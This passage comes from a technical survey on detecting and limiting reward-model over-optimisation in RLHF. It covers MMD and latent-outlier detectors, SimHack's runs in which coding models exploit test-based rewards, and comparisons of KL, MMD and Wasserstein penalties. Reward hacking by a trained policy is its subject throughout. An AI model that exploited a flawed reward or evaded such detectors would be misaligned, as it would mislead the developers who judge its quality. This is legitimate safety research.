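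The set-up resembles that of Coste and colleagues. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. In each of four cycles, the gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps under a very weak KL penalty (weight 0.0001). Every 300 steps, it answered 2,000 held-out prompts, and the proxy and gold models scored its answers. Most configurations had eight runs with different random seeds, and one had four.

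Wolf and colleagues first standardise each reward model's scores by subtracting that model's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which removes differences in zero point and scale. They then estimate the squared MMD between the two lists of standardised scores, using a squared-exponential (Gaussian) kernel.

They chose MMD because average scores can hide disagreement about the few highest-scoring responses, which matter most for training. Suppose the gold scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy gives the same scores except to 1% of responses, which it scores at 20. The proxy's average score is only 0.2 higher than the gold average. But the extreme scores raise the proxy's standard deviation to 2.2, so standardising puts the other 99% in a much narrower range than the gold scores. With a bandwidth of 1, the MMD is 0.27, compared with at most 0.014 without standardising.

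In every cycle of the experiments, MMD fell and then rose again at high KL divergence. The rise was fastest in the first cycle, in which gold reward dropped sharply beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. Responses had at most 256 tokens, so 200 nats is at least 0.78 nats per token.

Retraining the proxy on pooled comparisons from all cycles, and restarting the policy from the reference each time, narrowed the gap between average proxy and gold scores. Between 50 and 200 nats, pooling gave more gold reward than the other ways of combining the data. The main improvement over the first cycle came at higher divergences, where gold reward had collapsed in that cycle but now stayed positive. The gains shrank after the third cycle, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

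These results are strong evidence against using a fixed KL threshold as an alarm. The starting policy, prompts and training algorithm were the same in every cycle, but above 200 nats the gold reward was negative with the first proxy and positive with later proxies. The quality of the proxy affects the KL divergence from the reference only through the policy that the proxy produces.

The first proxy may also have been unusually weak. It was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. By the fourth cycle, the pooled data contained four times as many comparisons as the latest data alone. Mixing old and new comparisons without increasing the total did only slightly better than using the latest data alone, so most of the benefit of pooling probably came from the amount of data.

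An early warning would be valuable because over-optimisation can be hard to undo. In some runs, Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy in each cycle instead of restarting from the reference. Once these policies had over-optimised, they didn't recover even with retrained reward models, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth cycles.

### What this MMD can miss

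Standardising scores can remove the most obvious sign of over-optimisation. Suppose the proxy and gold scores both start normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training then raises the average proxy score to 2 and lowers the average gold score to −1, without changing the spread of either. If researchers standardise both again at this checkpoint, the two distributions are identical and the MMD is zero. If they keep the means and standard deviations from the start of training, the MMD is 0.95.

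Wolf and colleagues don't say which responses supply the mean and standard deviation, so it is unclear whether their MMD includes the gap between the averages. They plot the averages separately, so the gap is visible even if the MMD excludes it.

MMD also does not depend on which response received which score. In the table below, three responses are equally common and have gold scores of −1, 0 and 1. The MMD values use standardised scores and a bandwidth of 1.

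| Proxy scores for the three responses | Agreement with gold | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | Same scores | 0 |
| 1, 0, −1 | Opposite ranking | 0 |
| 0, 1, 10 | Same ranking | 0.21 |

The reversed scores have zero MMD from the gold scores, even though training against them would push the policy towards the worst response. The same happens whenever the gold scores are symmetric around their mean and the proxy equals minus the gold reward. The scores 0, 1 and 10 have a higher MMD, but best-of-n would choose the same responses with them as with the gold scores.

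Researchers who have both scores for every response can avoid this problem by calculating the correlation between the scores, or the share of response pairs that both reward models rank in the same order. Either check would reveal the reversed proxy.

The two lists of scores also come from the same responses, so they are not independent samples, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. This has little effect on the size of their estimate of squared MMD, because only 2,000 of the four million cross pairs compare two scores for the same response, and these can change the average estimate by at most 0.001. The dependence matters more for significance tests, because an ordinary permutation test assumes independent samples.

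Wolf and colleagues' experiments show that a low MMD doesn't guarantee a high gold reward. When they trained each proxy on only the latest comparisons, MMD stayed low throughout the final cycle, but the resulting policies earned less gold reward than those whose proxies were trained on the pooled data.

The method also needs gold scores for the policy's responses, and anyone who has those scores can plot their average and see when it falls. The MMD can add information about how the proxy goes wrong, but it can't replace a measurement of quality. Wolf and colleagues didn't test whether the MMD starts to rise before gold reward peaks.

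### Outliers in a reward model's internal space

Without a gold reward, developers can look for responses that are unlike anything the reference model produces. A harmless change of style can also make responses look unusual, so the comparison should ignore features that don't affect quality.

*InfoRM* (2024) attempts this with a reward model that has an information bottleneck. The model compresses a prompt and response into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation, and calculates the score from that list alone. Training favours representations that predict human preferences and penalises any other information they contain about the text. If this works, two responses that differ only in irrelevant ways have representations that are close together.

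The paper's detector, the cluster separation index (CSI), compares the policy's responses with the reference's in this space. An algorithm groups the policy's responses into clusters $C_1, C_2, \dots$ and finds the centre of each. It then measures the distance $d_i$ from each centre to the nearest response from the reference, and adds up the distances weighted by cluster size:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i.$$

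If 90 responses form a cluster 0.1 from the nearest reference response and ten form another at a distance of 5, the index is $90 \times 0.1 + 10 \times 5 = 59$, of which the smaller cluster contributes 50. But 100 responses in one cluster at a distance of 0.59 would also give 59, so the index doesn't show whether a few responses moved far or all of them moved slightly. It also grows with the number of responses, so developers should use the same number at every checkpoint or divide the index by that number.

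Unlike MMD, the index can miss a loss of diversity completely. If a policy always gives the same response, and the reference occasionally gives it too, the distance to the nearest reference response is zero.

The researchers tested the index on a policy trained against an ordinary reward model, using Anthropic-Helpful, a public set of requests for help. The index jumped between 600 and 700 training steps, as outliers appeared in the latent space, and stayed high. The researchers had GPT-4 judge which responses were over-optimised, and in a plot of the latent space most of these lay far from the reference's responses. The researchers acknowledge that the detector has some latency and requires extra responses to a set of test prompts.

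### From a distance to an outlier rate

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend this work with a measure that doesn't need clusters. It uses the same kind of reward model, with a latent representation of 128 or 256 numbers. They calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the reference's representations, and then give each policy response $s$ a squared Mahalanobis distance:

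$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

This distance is measured in standard deviations rather than raw units. Suppose the representation consists of two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 among the reference model's responses. A response that differs from the mean by 0.5 in the first number has $D^2 = 0.25$, which is unremarkable, but the same difference in the second number gives $D^2 = 25$.

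If the reference's representations follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows the chi-squared distribution (a distribution for sums of squares, not the chi-squared divergence). This gives each response a p-value, the chance that a response from the reference would lie at least as far out. Miao and colleagues call a response an outlier if its p-value is below 0.01, and track the share of outliers during training. When each representation consists of two numbers, a response is an outlier if its $D^2$ is above 9.21.

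They tested the measure with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three main datasets, and checked the outlier pattern on 15 datasets in total. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4 to label a response as over-optimised if it repeated itself severely, refused a harmless request or strayed far from the question. These responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than other responses from the same policies. The share of outliers stayed low early in training and later rose sharply for policies trained against an ordinary reward model.

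In a test with one model and dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated over-optimised responses from normal ones. The two groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, was close to zero for all responses.

Miao and colleagues also used the outlier share to decide when to stop training. On two datasets, the resulting policy did better in GPT-4's comparisons than both a policy trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. This is more useful evidence than the plots of outliers because it shows that using the outlier share to stop training improved a separate measure of quality.

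But GPT-4's labels cover failures that are easy to notice. A fluent answer that contains a false claim meets none of the three criteria, so the experiments don't show whether the detector would catch it. GPT-4 also judged the final policies, and it may have missed the same faults when labelling and when judging.

### False alarms

Outliers are a less reliable sign of over-optimisation in an ordinary reward model. Both papers found that responses far from the reference's in the internal space of an ordinary reward model were often not over-optimised. Developers who want to use either detector therefore have to train a reward model with a bottleneck, although they can train the policy against a different reward model.

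Even an unchanged policy produces outliers. With a p-value threshold of 0.01, about 1% of its responses should count as outliers if the normal approximation is exact. In a sample of 500 responses, that means five on average, and ten or more about 3% of the time. Suppose developers stop training whenever the share of outliers reaches 2%. If they test a fresh sample of 500 at each of 20 checkpoints, they would stop nearly half of all runs even if the policy never moved.

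The true false-alarm rate could be higher. Miao and colleagues make the reference's distribution look more normal by keeping only responses within a high-probability region, which reduces the estimated spread. A fresh, unfiltered sample from the reference would therefore tend to contain more than 1% outliers. Developers can measure the rate by applying the detector to such a sample before training. The papers show the separation between over-optimised and normal responses mainly in plots, which don't give the false-alarm rate at a chosen threshold.

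Using a detector can also make it less reliable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that detectors come under optimisation pressure when developers use them for early stopping or as training penalties. A penalty pushes the policy directly towards failures that the detector misses. Early stopping creates weaker pressure. Developers who compare many runs and keep the one with the fewest outliers may favour runs whose faults do not appear as outliers.

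### Signals from the policy and the reward model

Huang and colleagues compared the policy's internal activations for pairs of responses. The activations were less similar when one response was preferred and the other rejected than when both had the same label, and this gap widened in deeper layers. Pairs with more similar activations also tended to have closer reward scores.

This suggests that hidden states contain information about quality that developers could use in a detector. But Huang and colleagues use the activations to update the reward model during training, not to decide when to stop. The activations also change as the policy trains, so a threshold set at the start may not suit later checkpoints.

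Developers can also test the reward model without measuring drift. The survey describes Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled changes to the policy's responses during training. For example, a developer could add headings and bold text to an answer without changing its content. If the score rises, the reward model favours formatting, and the policy may learn to exploit this. Such a test can reveal a fault while the policy is still close to the reference, when the distance gives no warning, but only if someone thinks to test for that fault.

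### Does distance from the reference predict the peak?

Apparently no one has published a test of whether the MMD between a policy's responses and its reference's predicts where gold reward peaks. Wolf and colleagues measured MMD between reward scores, not responses, and *Model Equality Testing* compared ways of serving a model rather than stages of training.

A convincing test would need many training runs. Within a single run, KL, MMD and the number of training steps all tend to grow, so any of them can appear to predict a fall in true reward late in training. Researchers would have to vary the proxy, the preference data and the training settings, and check whether gold reward peaks at a similar MMD across runs. If it peaked at KL divergences of 10, 40 and 90 nats in three runs but always near an MMD of 0.3, MMD would be the better warning sign. They would also need to set a warning threshold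 on some runs and test it on others.

No such threshold is likely to work for every reward model, because the peak also depends on the proxy's errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly objects that tracking a policy's distribution doesn't reveal the direction of a shift.

Large probability ratios give a reason to distrust the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues retrain it on old comparisons, weighting each pair by the product of its two responses' probability ratios between the current policy and the reference. Their upper bound on the retrained model's excess loss grows in proportion to the largest weight $W$, while the bound's sampling-error term shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If each response in a pair can be up to ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference, $W$ is 100, and keeping the sampling-error term as small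 as with equal weights would take 10,000 times as many comparisons. The actual error may be much smaller, because the bound covers the worst case. The bound suggests that developers should collect new labels when the ratios become large, but it doesn't show that quality has already fallen.

Evidence from coding tasks suggests that other factors also affect when a failure occurs. *SimHack* (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on LeetCode programming problems and tracked when the models began to exploit the reward in detectable ways. A model's initial tendency to exploit the reward was not enough to predict when this would begin, which also depended on the training settings and on chance. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made the exploitation worse, and sampling more responses per prompt made it start sooner.

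The paper's simulator predicts a distribution of onset times for a planned run without running it. Its predictions were more accurate than estimates based on five real runs with the same settings. Training changes chosen using the simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% in later runs and improved task performance. This approach doesn't use distance from the reference, and it covers only exploitation that an automatic check can recognise. But if chance alone can shift the onset, a stopping point copied from one run may be wrong even for a run with identical settings.

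### A measurement procedure

The evidence so far supports using distances to decide where to look and direct judgements of quality to decide whether to stop. The following procedure does this, with illustrative sample sizes.

1. **Fix the prompts and settings.** Choose about 400 prompts that resemble real use and don't appear in training. Keep the system prompt, sampling temperature, length limit, kernel and bandwidth the same throughout.

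2. **Sample from the reference.** Draw 20 responses per prompt from the original model and split them into two groups of ten. The average per-prompt squared MMD between the groups shows what sampling noise produces when nothing has changed. Repeating the split at random many times gives a range of such values.

3. **Sample afresh from each checkpoint.** Draw ten new responses per prompt from the current policy. Responses saved from earlier in training came from a different policy and would understate recent drift.

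4. **Calculate MMD for each prompt and then average.** Comparing ten policy responses with ten reference responses gives a noisy estimate for a single prompt, but the noise largely cancels over 400 prompts. Look at the prompts with the highest values as well, and draw more responses for those before drawing conclusions, because some will be high by chance.

5. **Calculate KL on the same policy responses.** Report it per response and per token, together with the largest individual log-ratios. These can reveal a rare response that has become more common, which both averages may hide.

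6. **Judge quality on a schedule.** Ask people to compare the current policy's responses with those of an earlier checkpoint, without telling them which is which. Do this at regular intervals and also whenever a distance jumps. A policy can exploit length or formatting while it is still close to its reference, so waiting for an alarm would miss some failures.

The two distances can also be used to check each other. For a kernel bounded by 1, the average squared MMD can't exceed twice the average KL divergence. If the estimates exceed this limit by more than sampling noise can explain, the measurement is probably wrong. A likely cause is that the software samples responses at one temperature and calculates their probabilities at another.

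If KL rises while MMD stays within the range for the reference, the policy may have changed its wording in ways that the kernel treats as similar, or made some rare responses more common. Reading the responses with the largest log-ratios should help distinguish these cases. If MMD rises as well, the change is large enough to appear in the kernel's features. Sorting the responses by the witness function shows which ones are most typical of the new policy, and a reader can then check whether they are better answers, longer answers or mistakes.

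Human comparisons are expensive, but a few hundred can give evidence of a moderate fall in true reward. With one comparison on each of 400 prompts, a win rate near 50% against the earlier checkpoint has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. A win rate of 45% would be two standard errors below equality, which is enough to justify pausing and collecting more judgements. Detecting a smaller fall takes many more comparisons, because halving the standard error requires four times as many.

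A large reward model or another language model can score responses at every checkpoint more cheaply than people can. This scorer should not be the proxy or a model trained on the proxy's scores, and people should check a sample of its judgements on the current policy's responses. Even if it agrees with people on the reference's responses, it may agree less as the policy moves, for the same reason that the proxy becomes less accurate.

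After choosing a checkpoint, developers should test it again on new prompts with new human judgements. Picking the best of 20 checkpoints on one set of prompts favours those that scored high by chance, so the chosen checkpoint's score is likely to overstate its quality.

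## Does penalising a different distance during training preserve more true reward?

There is too little evidence to say that penalising a different distance preserves more true reward. A Wasserstein penalty has improved a language model's judged quality, and adding an MMD term to a KL penalty has made an image model's outputs more varied. Neither experiment tracked a gold reward during training, so neither shows that the new penalty preserves true quality for longer.

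### What the KL penalty achieves

Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size. At a given KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised one but no measurably higher gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The penalty only made gold reward settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and stopping the unpenalised run at that point would have done about as well.

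In the unpenalised run, PPO still limited how far each update could move the policy from its recent version, which indirectly slowed its movement away from the reference. Gao and colleagues observed that this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but could not explain why. They also warned that their result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

Later results are compatible with the early-stopping account. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the best KL penalty did far better than no penalty, but this could be because the run without a penalty went on too long and the penalty had the same effect as stopping sooner. In tests by Miao and colleagues, early stopping beat a KL penalty.

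Training recipes for reasoning models use different penalties. GRPO adds a KL penalty, estimated with k3, to its loss, while Zhang and Ba measure the distance from a moving average of the policy. When a program checks the final answer, there is no learned reward model to become less accurate as the policy moves, so developers have one less reason to keep the policy close to the reference. They may still want a penalty to protect older abilities or keep the reasoning readable.

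If Gao and colleagues are right about KL, a different penalty has to lead the policy to responses with a higher gold reward than any KL-penalised or unpenalised run reaches, not just stop it at a better moment. Testing this requires tuning each penalty's weight separately and comparing the gold rewards, ideally at the same proxy reward as well.

### MMD penalties in offline reinforcement learning

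In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of another policy's actions and can't try anything new. It uses a network, the Q-function, to estimate the future reward of each action. The network can badly overrate actions missing from the log, and a policy that maximises its estimates will choose them, much as an RLHF policy finds responses that a reward model overrates. The errors also build up, because training fits each estimate partly to the estimate for the next step.

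*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) introduced BEAR, a method designed to keep the policy within the support of the logged policy, meaning the set of actions the logged policy sometimes takes. Suppose the logged policy takes a good action 5% of the time and a poor one 95% of the time. A support constraint allows the new policy to always take the good action, whereas a KL penalty discourages this because the divergence is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats.

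BEAR enforces this constraint with an estimate of MMD, because the log contains samples of actions but not their probabilities. MMD doesn't measure support, however. In the example, an exact-match kernel gives an MMD of 1.34, close to the maximum of 1.41, although the new policy stays within the support. The argument for using MMD is that, with small and medium-sized samples, a policy's estimated MMD from the logged policy was found to be similar to its MMD from a uniform distribution over the logged policy's support.

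*Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which builds on BEAR, objects that this justification is largely empirical. It also reports numerical instability on some narrow datasets and argues that the constraint stops the agent from generalising beyond its data.

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combined such methods in one framework, BRAC, which lets researchers switch between KL, MMD and Wasserstein penalties. A successor, *BRAC+* (2021), compared KL with MMD on six datasets from simulated robots, using three random seeds per setting. KL generally did better. Its advantage was slight on two datasets from a mediocre controller, but very large on two that combined mediocre and expert behaviour, where the MMD policies did no better than a policy that imitated the logged data.

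The paper's explanation is that the logged policy had several separate clusters of actions, and MMD assigned a low penalty to actions outside them. Suppose half the logged actions are −1 and half are +1, and the kernel is Gaussian with a bandwidth of 2. A policy that always chooses 0 has an MMD of 0.20, and one that always chooses +1 has an MMD of 0.44, so the penalty is lower for the action missing from the log. KL divergence is infinite for the first policy and 0.69 nats for the second. Narrowing the bandwidth to 0.5 changes the MMD values to 1.11 and 0.71, which gives the missing action the larger penalty.

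A language model could have the same problem if a response's embedding lay between those of two good but incompatible answers. BEAR's main reason for choosing MMD also doesn't apply to RLHF, where developers can compute both models' probabilities. An MMD penalty would need a different justification, such as that its kernel ignores harmless changes in wording.

### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

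The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another, given a distance between each pair of items. In the earlier picture-labelling example, policy A moved 0.85 of the probability from "cat" to "kitten" and policy B moved the same amount from "cat" to "table". If "cat" and "kitten" are 0.2 apart and every other pair of labels is 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance is 0.17 for A and 0.85 for B, whereas the KL divergence is the same for both.

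Na and colleagues turned this distance into a training penalty, Wasserstein Policy Regularization. At each position in a response, the penalty compares the two models' distributions over the next token. It weights the exchange of two tokens by the straight-line distance between their embeddings, which come from the reference model and stay fixed during training. These distances form a matrix $C$ with a row and a column for every token.

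Finding the cheapest way to move the probability exactly would take too long at every position. The method therefore subtracts an entropy term, which favours spreading the probability over many routes, and minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,C_{ij} - \frac{1}{\lambda} H(P).$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability moved from token $i$ in the policy to token $j$ in the reference, so the rows of $P$ must add up to the policy's probabilities and the columns to the reference's. $H$ is the entropy, and a larger $\lambda$ brings the result closer to the true Wasserstein distance. The solution always has the form $P_{ij} = u_i\,e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}\,v_j$, so it's enough to find $u_i$ and $v_j$.

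The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the values of $u_i$ and $v_j$ iteratively. It rescales every $u_i$ so that the rows have the right totals, then rescales every $v_j$ to correct the column totals, which slightly changes the row totals. Repeating these steps brings both sets of totals closer to their targets. Na and colleagues used up to 10 rounds for summaries and 50 for dialogue.

The result also gives a price for each token, $\phi_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log u_i$, known as a dual variable. It is the rate at which the distance grows when the policy gives token $i$ more probability. Whenever the policy writes that token, training subtracts $\beta\phi_i$ from the reward, where a KL penalty would subtract $\beta$ times the log-ratio. In the labelling example, without the entropy term, policy A pays $0.2\beta$ more for "kitten" than for "cat", and policy B pays $\beta$ more for "table" than for "cat".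 A KL penalty charges both about $5.8\beta$ more. (The paper's algorithm has a minus sign in front of $\phi$, presumably a misprint, because it contradicts the paper's derivation and would reward drift.)

The values $\phi_i$ are fixed only up to a constant, since adding the same amount to all of them can be offset elsewhere in the calculation. Na and colleagues drop this constant because it doesn't affect the choice of token at a given position. But the constant can differ between contexts, and earlier tokens determine which context the policy reaches, so dropping it could distort the penalty those tokens receive for what follows them.

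Two shortcuts reduce the computation needed for the penalty. Each token can be exchanged only with its 512 nearest neighbours, and the calculation keeps the 128 most likely tokens from each model, plus the token the policy wrote, and lumps the rest together. On four A100 GPUs, 1,000 training steps took 4.59 hours instead of 4.48, or 2.5% longer. Peak memory rose more, from 64 to 79 gigabytes in a test on one GPU.

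### How well the Wasserstein penalty did

In the main experiments, the researchers used PPO to train Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. For each penalty, they tried eight weights and reported the best model. GPT-4o then compared that model's responses with those of the instruction-tuned starting model and of the KL-penalised model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

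| Penalty | Summaries, against start | Summaries, against KL | Dialogue, against start | Dialogue, against KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, usual direction | 84.8 | – | 82.8 | – |
| KL, opposite direction | 31.6 | 4.0 | 80.8 | 56.4 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.0 | 20.4 | 74.4 | 42.4 |
| Alpha-divergence (0.5) | 72.4 | 30.4 | 79.2 | 52.4 |
| Total variation | 36.4 | 5.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| Chi-squared | 90.4 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 34.4 |
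| Wasserstein | 92.4 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 61.6 |

The Wasserstein penalty did best in every column. Each figure comes from 50 prompts drawn five times, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the advantage over KL is unlikely to be sampling noise. But only the evaluation was repeated, and retraining with the same method might give a different policy. Several of the other penalties did well on one task and very badly on the other. Na and colleagues attribute the low scores to exploding probability ratios and unstable training. If they are right, those scores are weak evidence of how well the distances preserve quality.

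The advantage was smaller on other models. The Wasserstein penalty beat KL in 56.0% of dialogue comparisons with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in 53.2% of summary comparisons with Gemma-7B. With the same number of comparisons, 53.2% is only about one standard error above 50%.

An experiment on programming problems comes closest to measuring true reward, because its reward depended on whether the code ran and how many unit tests it passed. CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79% of 5,000 problems at the first attempt after training with the Wasserstein penalty, 8.32% with the KL penalty and 7.84% before reinforcement learning. The difference between the penalties is about 23 problems, which could be chance. The experiment also can't show what happens when a learned proxy is wrong, because running the tests is already close to a direct measure of success.

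It isn't clear that accounting for meaning produced the gains. Increasing the Sinkhorn algorithm's rounds from 10 to 30 reduced the win rate against KL on summaries from 60.8% to 53.6%, and cutting them to 5 reduced it to 32.8%. The algorithm becomes more accurate with more rounds, so the extra rounds shouldn't have hurt if the distance itself were responsible for the gains.

The penalty is also only weakly related to similarity between whole responses. Na and colleagues compared it with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The correlation was 0.22 for summaries and 0.17 for dialogue, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for the KL penalty. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 5% of the variation. The two penalties had a correlation of 0.92 with each other, so they mostly penalised the same tokens.

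One reason may be that the method compares single tokens. Replacing "big" with "large" adds little to the penalty, but turning "The committee postponed the vote" into "The vote was postponed" replaces "committee" with "vote", which is penalised as if the topic had changed. The penalty can also be too low when a small word reverses the meaning of a sentence. In one of the paper's examples, a driver blocks a tailgater by letting a gate come down between them. The Wasserstein-trained model's summary instead describes the gate as "raised up blocking him out". GPT-4o still chose it over the KL-trained model's summary, which invented a minor collision.

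The published comparisons show only the best policy for each penalty, so they don't show how quality changed during training. A plot of gold reward against proxy reward would show whether the Wasserstein penalty prevents exploitation of the reward model or just suits these training settings better.

### Turning MMD into a reward for each sample

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, use MMD while training image generators. These models turn random noise into an image through many small steps, and a network gives the direction of each step. The probability of a finished image is too hard to compute, so developers usually replace the KL penalty with one on the squared difference between the new and original models' directions. That also penalises changes to the steps that don't change the finished images.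 Passaro and colleagues keep this penalty and add an MMD penalty that depends only on the finished images.

MMD describes a whole set of samples, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward for each one. That reward can be derived from how squared MMD changes when a policy moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of its probability to a single response $y$, taking it proportionally from all its responses. Squared MMD contains the average similarity between two of the policy's responses, minus twice the average similarity between a policy response and a reference response. The change in the first part includes $2\varepsilon$ times the average similarity of $y$ to the policy's responses, and the change in the second includes $-2\varepsilon$ times its average similarity to the reference's. The other changes are the same for every $y$, apart from negligible terms in $\varepsilon^2$.

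So the policy reduces MMD fastest by favouring responses with a high value of

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[k(y,z)] - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[k(y,y')].$$

The penalty raises a response's reward for resembling the reference's responses and lowers it for resembling the policy's own. This adjustment is the unscaled witness function with its sign reversed. In the toy example with "Yes" and "No", it pushes the policy away from "Yes!", which has become much more common, and towards "No.", which the policy now rarely produces.

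Adding $\lambda$ times this reward to the proxy reward changes the optimum under a KL penalty to

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) + \lambda\, r_{\text{MMD}}(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the usual exponential reweighting, except that $r_{\text{MMD}}$ depends on $\pi^*$ itself. This means the right-hand side can't be calculated in advance, so the reward is recomputed during training as the policy changes.

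For each prompt, the method generates 24 images and compares each one with the other 23 and with eight images from the original model. It measures distance between the generator's internal compressed versions of the images, so it doesn't need a separate embedding network. The training algorithm treats the resulting reward as a plain number, so it doesn't have to differentiate the kernel.

### More diversity at the same reward

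The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, arranging objects to match a prompt and writing legible text inside an image. They compared each method at the first checkpoint that reached a given task reward, so that a method wouldn't look safer just because it had learned less. They also tested two alternatives to MMD. One rewards images for differing from one another, as measured by DreamSim, a model of perceived similarity. The other uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of image features.

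The table shows results at a task reward of 0.96, averaged over three training runs. Drift is the Fréchet distance from the original model's images, and diversity is the average DreamSim distance between images for the same prompt. For text, the KL-only row uses the largest KL weight at which all three runs reached that reward.

| Method | Objects: drift | Objects: diversity | Text: drift | Text: diversity |
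|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.302 | 0 | 0.258 |
| KL penalty only | 119.9 | 0.174 | 136.8 | 0.192 |
| With MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 | 124.9 | 0.197 |
| With Fréchet | 112.0 | 0.193 | 121.5 | 0.213 |
| With DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 | 136.1 | 0.224 |

With MMD, the paper reports at best about 13% more diversity and 10% less drift. Its largest gains overall were 29% more diversity, with the DreamSim reward, and 12% less drift, with the Fréchet reward. On the object task, training with only a KL penalty reduced diversity from 0.302 to 0.174, and MMD recovered about a sixth of that loss.

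Similarly, the 7% of extra training time reported for MMD comes from a single comparison, which measured the time to reach a reward of 0.95 on the object task against a KL-only run with a heavier KL weight. With equal KL weights, MMD took about 39% longer to reach that reward. On the text task, it took about 22% longer than the KL-only run in the table. Each training step took only about 9% longer, so most of the delay came from slower learning.

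### Does the benefit carry over to true reward?

Passaro and colleagues also scored the images with two models of human preference, ImageReward and PickScore. The scores were comparable with and without the new rewards, so the added diversity didn't clearly improve the quality of individual images. This check is limited because people may value variety across images, which a model scoring one image at a time can't measure. Passaro and colleagues also note that staying close to the original model preserves its biases.

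The paper also shows that drift and preference scores can rise together. A generator that other researchers had trained on the object task, PickScore and related scores had much higher preference scores than any other method. It also drifted further on one of the two drift measures than a version trained on the object task alone. Its preference scores may overstate its quality, since they were part of its training reward.

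Developers could apply the same reward to text without changing its formula. Algorithms such as GRPO already draw several responses per prompt, so developers would only need to add some responses from the reference model and choose a kernel. Choosing a kernel is harder for text than for images, because complete responses have no representation as convenient as the internal representations available for images.

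An MMD penalty can also work against an improvement. Suppose the reference solves a problem 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. Training raises the success rate to 90% and splits the remaining 10% equally among the wrong answers. With an exact-match kernel, $r_{\text{MMD}}$ is −0.60 for the correct answer and 0.09 for each wrong one, so it pushes the policy back towards the wrong answers, as a KL penalty also does.

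The earlier example with three responses (a good one, a bad one and a rare bad one that the proxy overrates) shows how much depends on the kernel. Suppose developers replace the KL penalty with a squared-MMD penalty of weight $\lambda$, using an exact-match kernel. As long as no probability reaches zero, the optimum is

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)-\bar r}{2\lambda},$$

where $\bar r = 4/3$ is the plain average of the three proxy scores, 1, 0 and 3. The good response scores below this average, so it loses probability from the start, and no value of $\lambda$ improves true reward. At $\lambda = 2$, for example, true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.41. The penalty fails because it charges for the amount of probability moved, without regard to how rare the overrated response was.

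Suppose the kernel gives the first two responses a similarity of 0.9 and treats the third, overrated response as unlike either. Moving probability from the second response to the first then adds little to the penalty, while moving it to the third adds much more. At $\lambda = 5.7$, true reward reaches 0.88, compared with 0.66 under the best KL penalty. But if the overrated response resembles the good one instead, as a fluent false answer might resemble a correct one, moving probability from the good response to the overrated one adds the least to the penalty, and true reward falls again.
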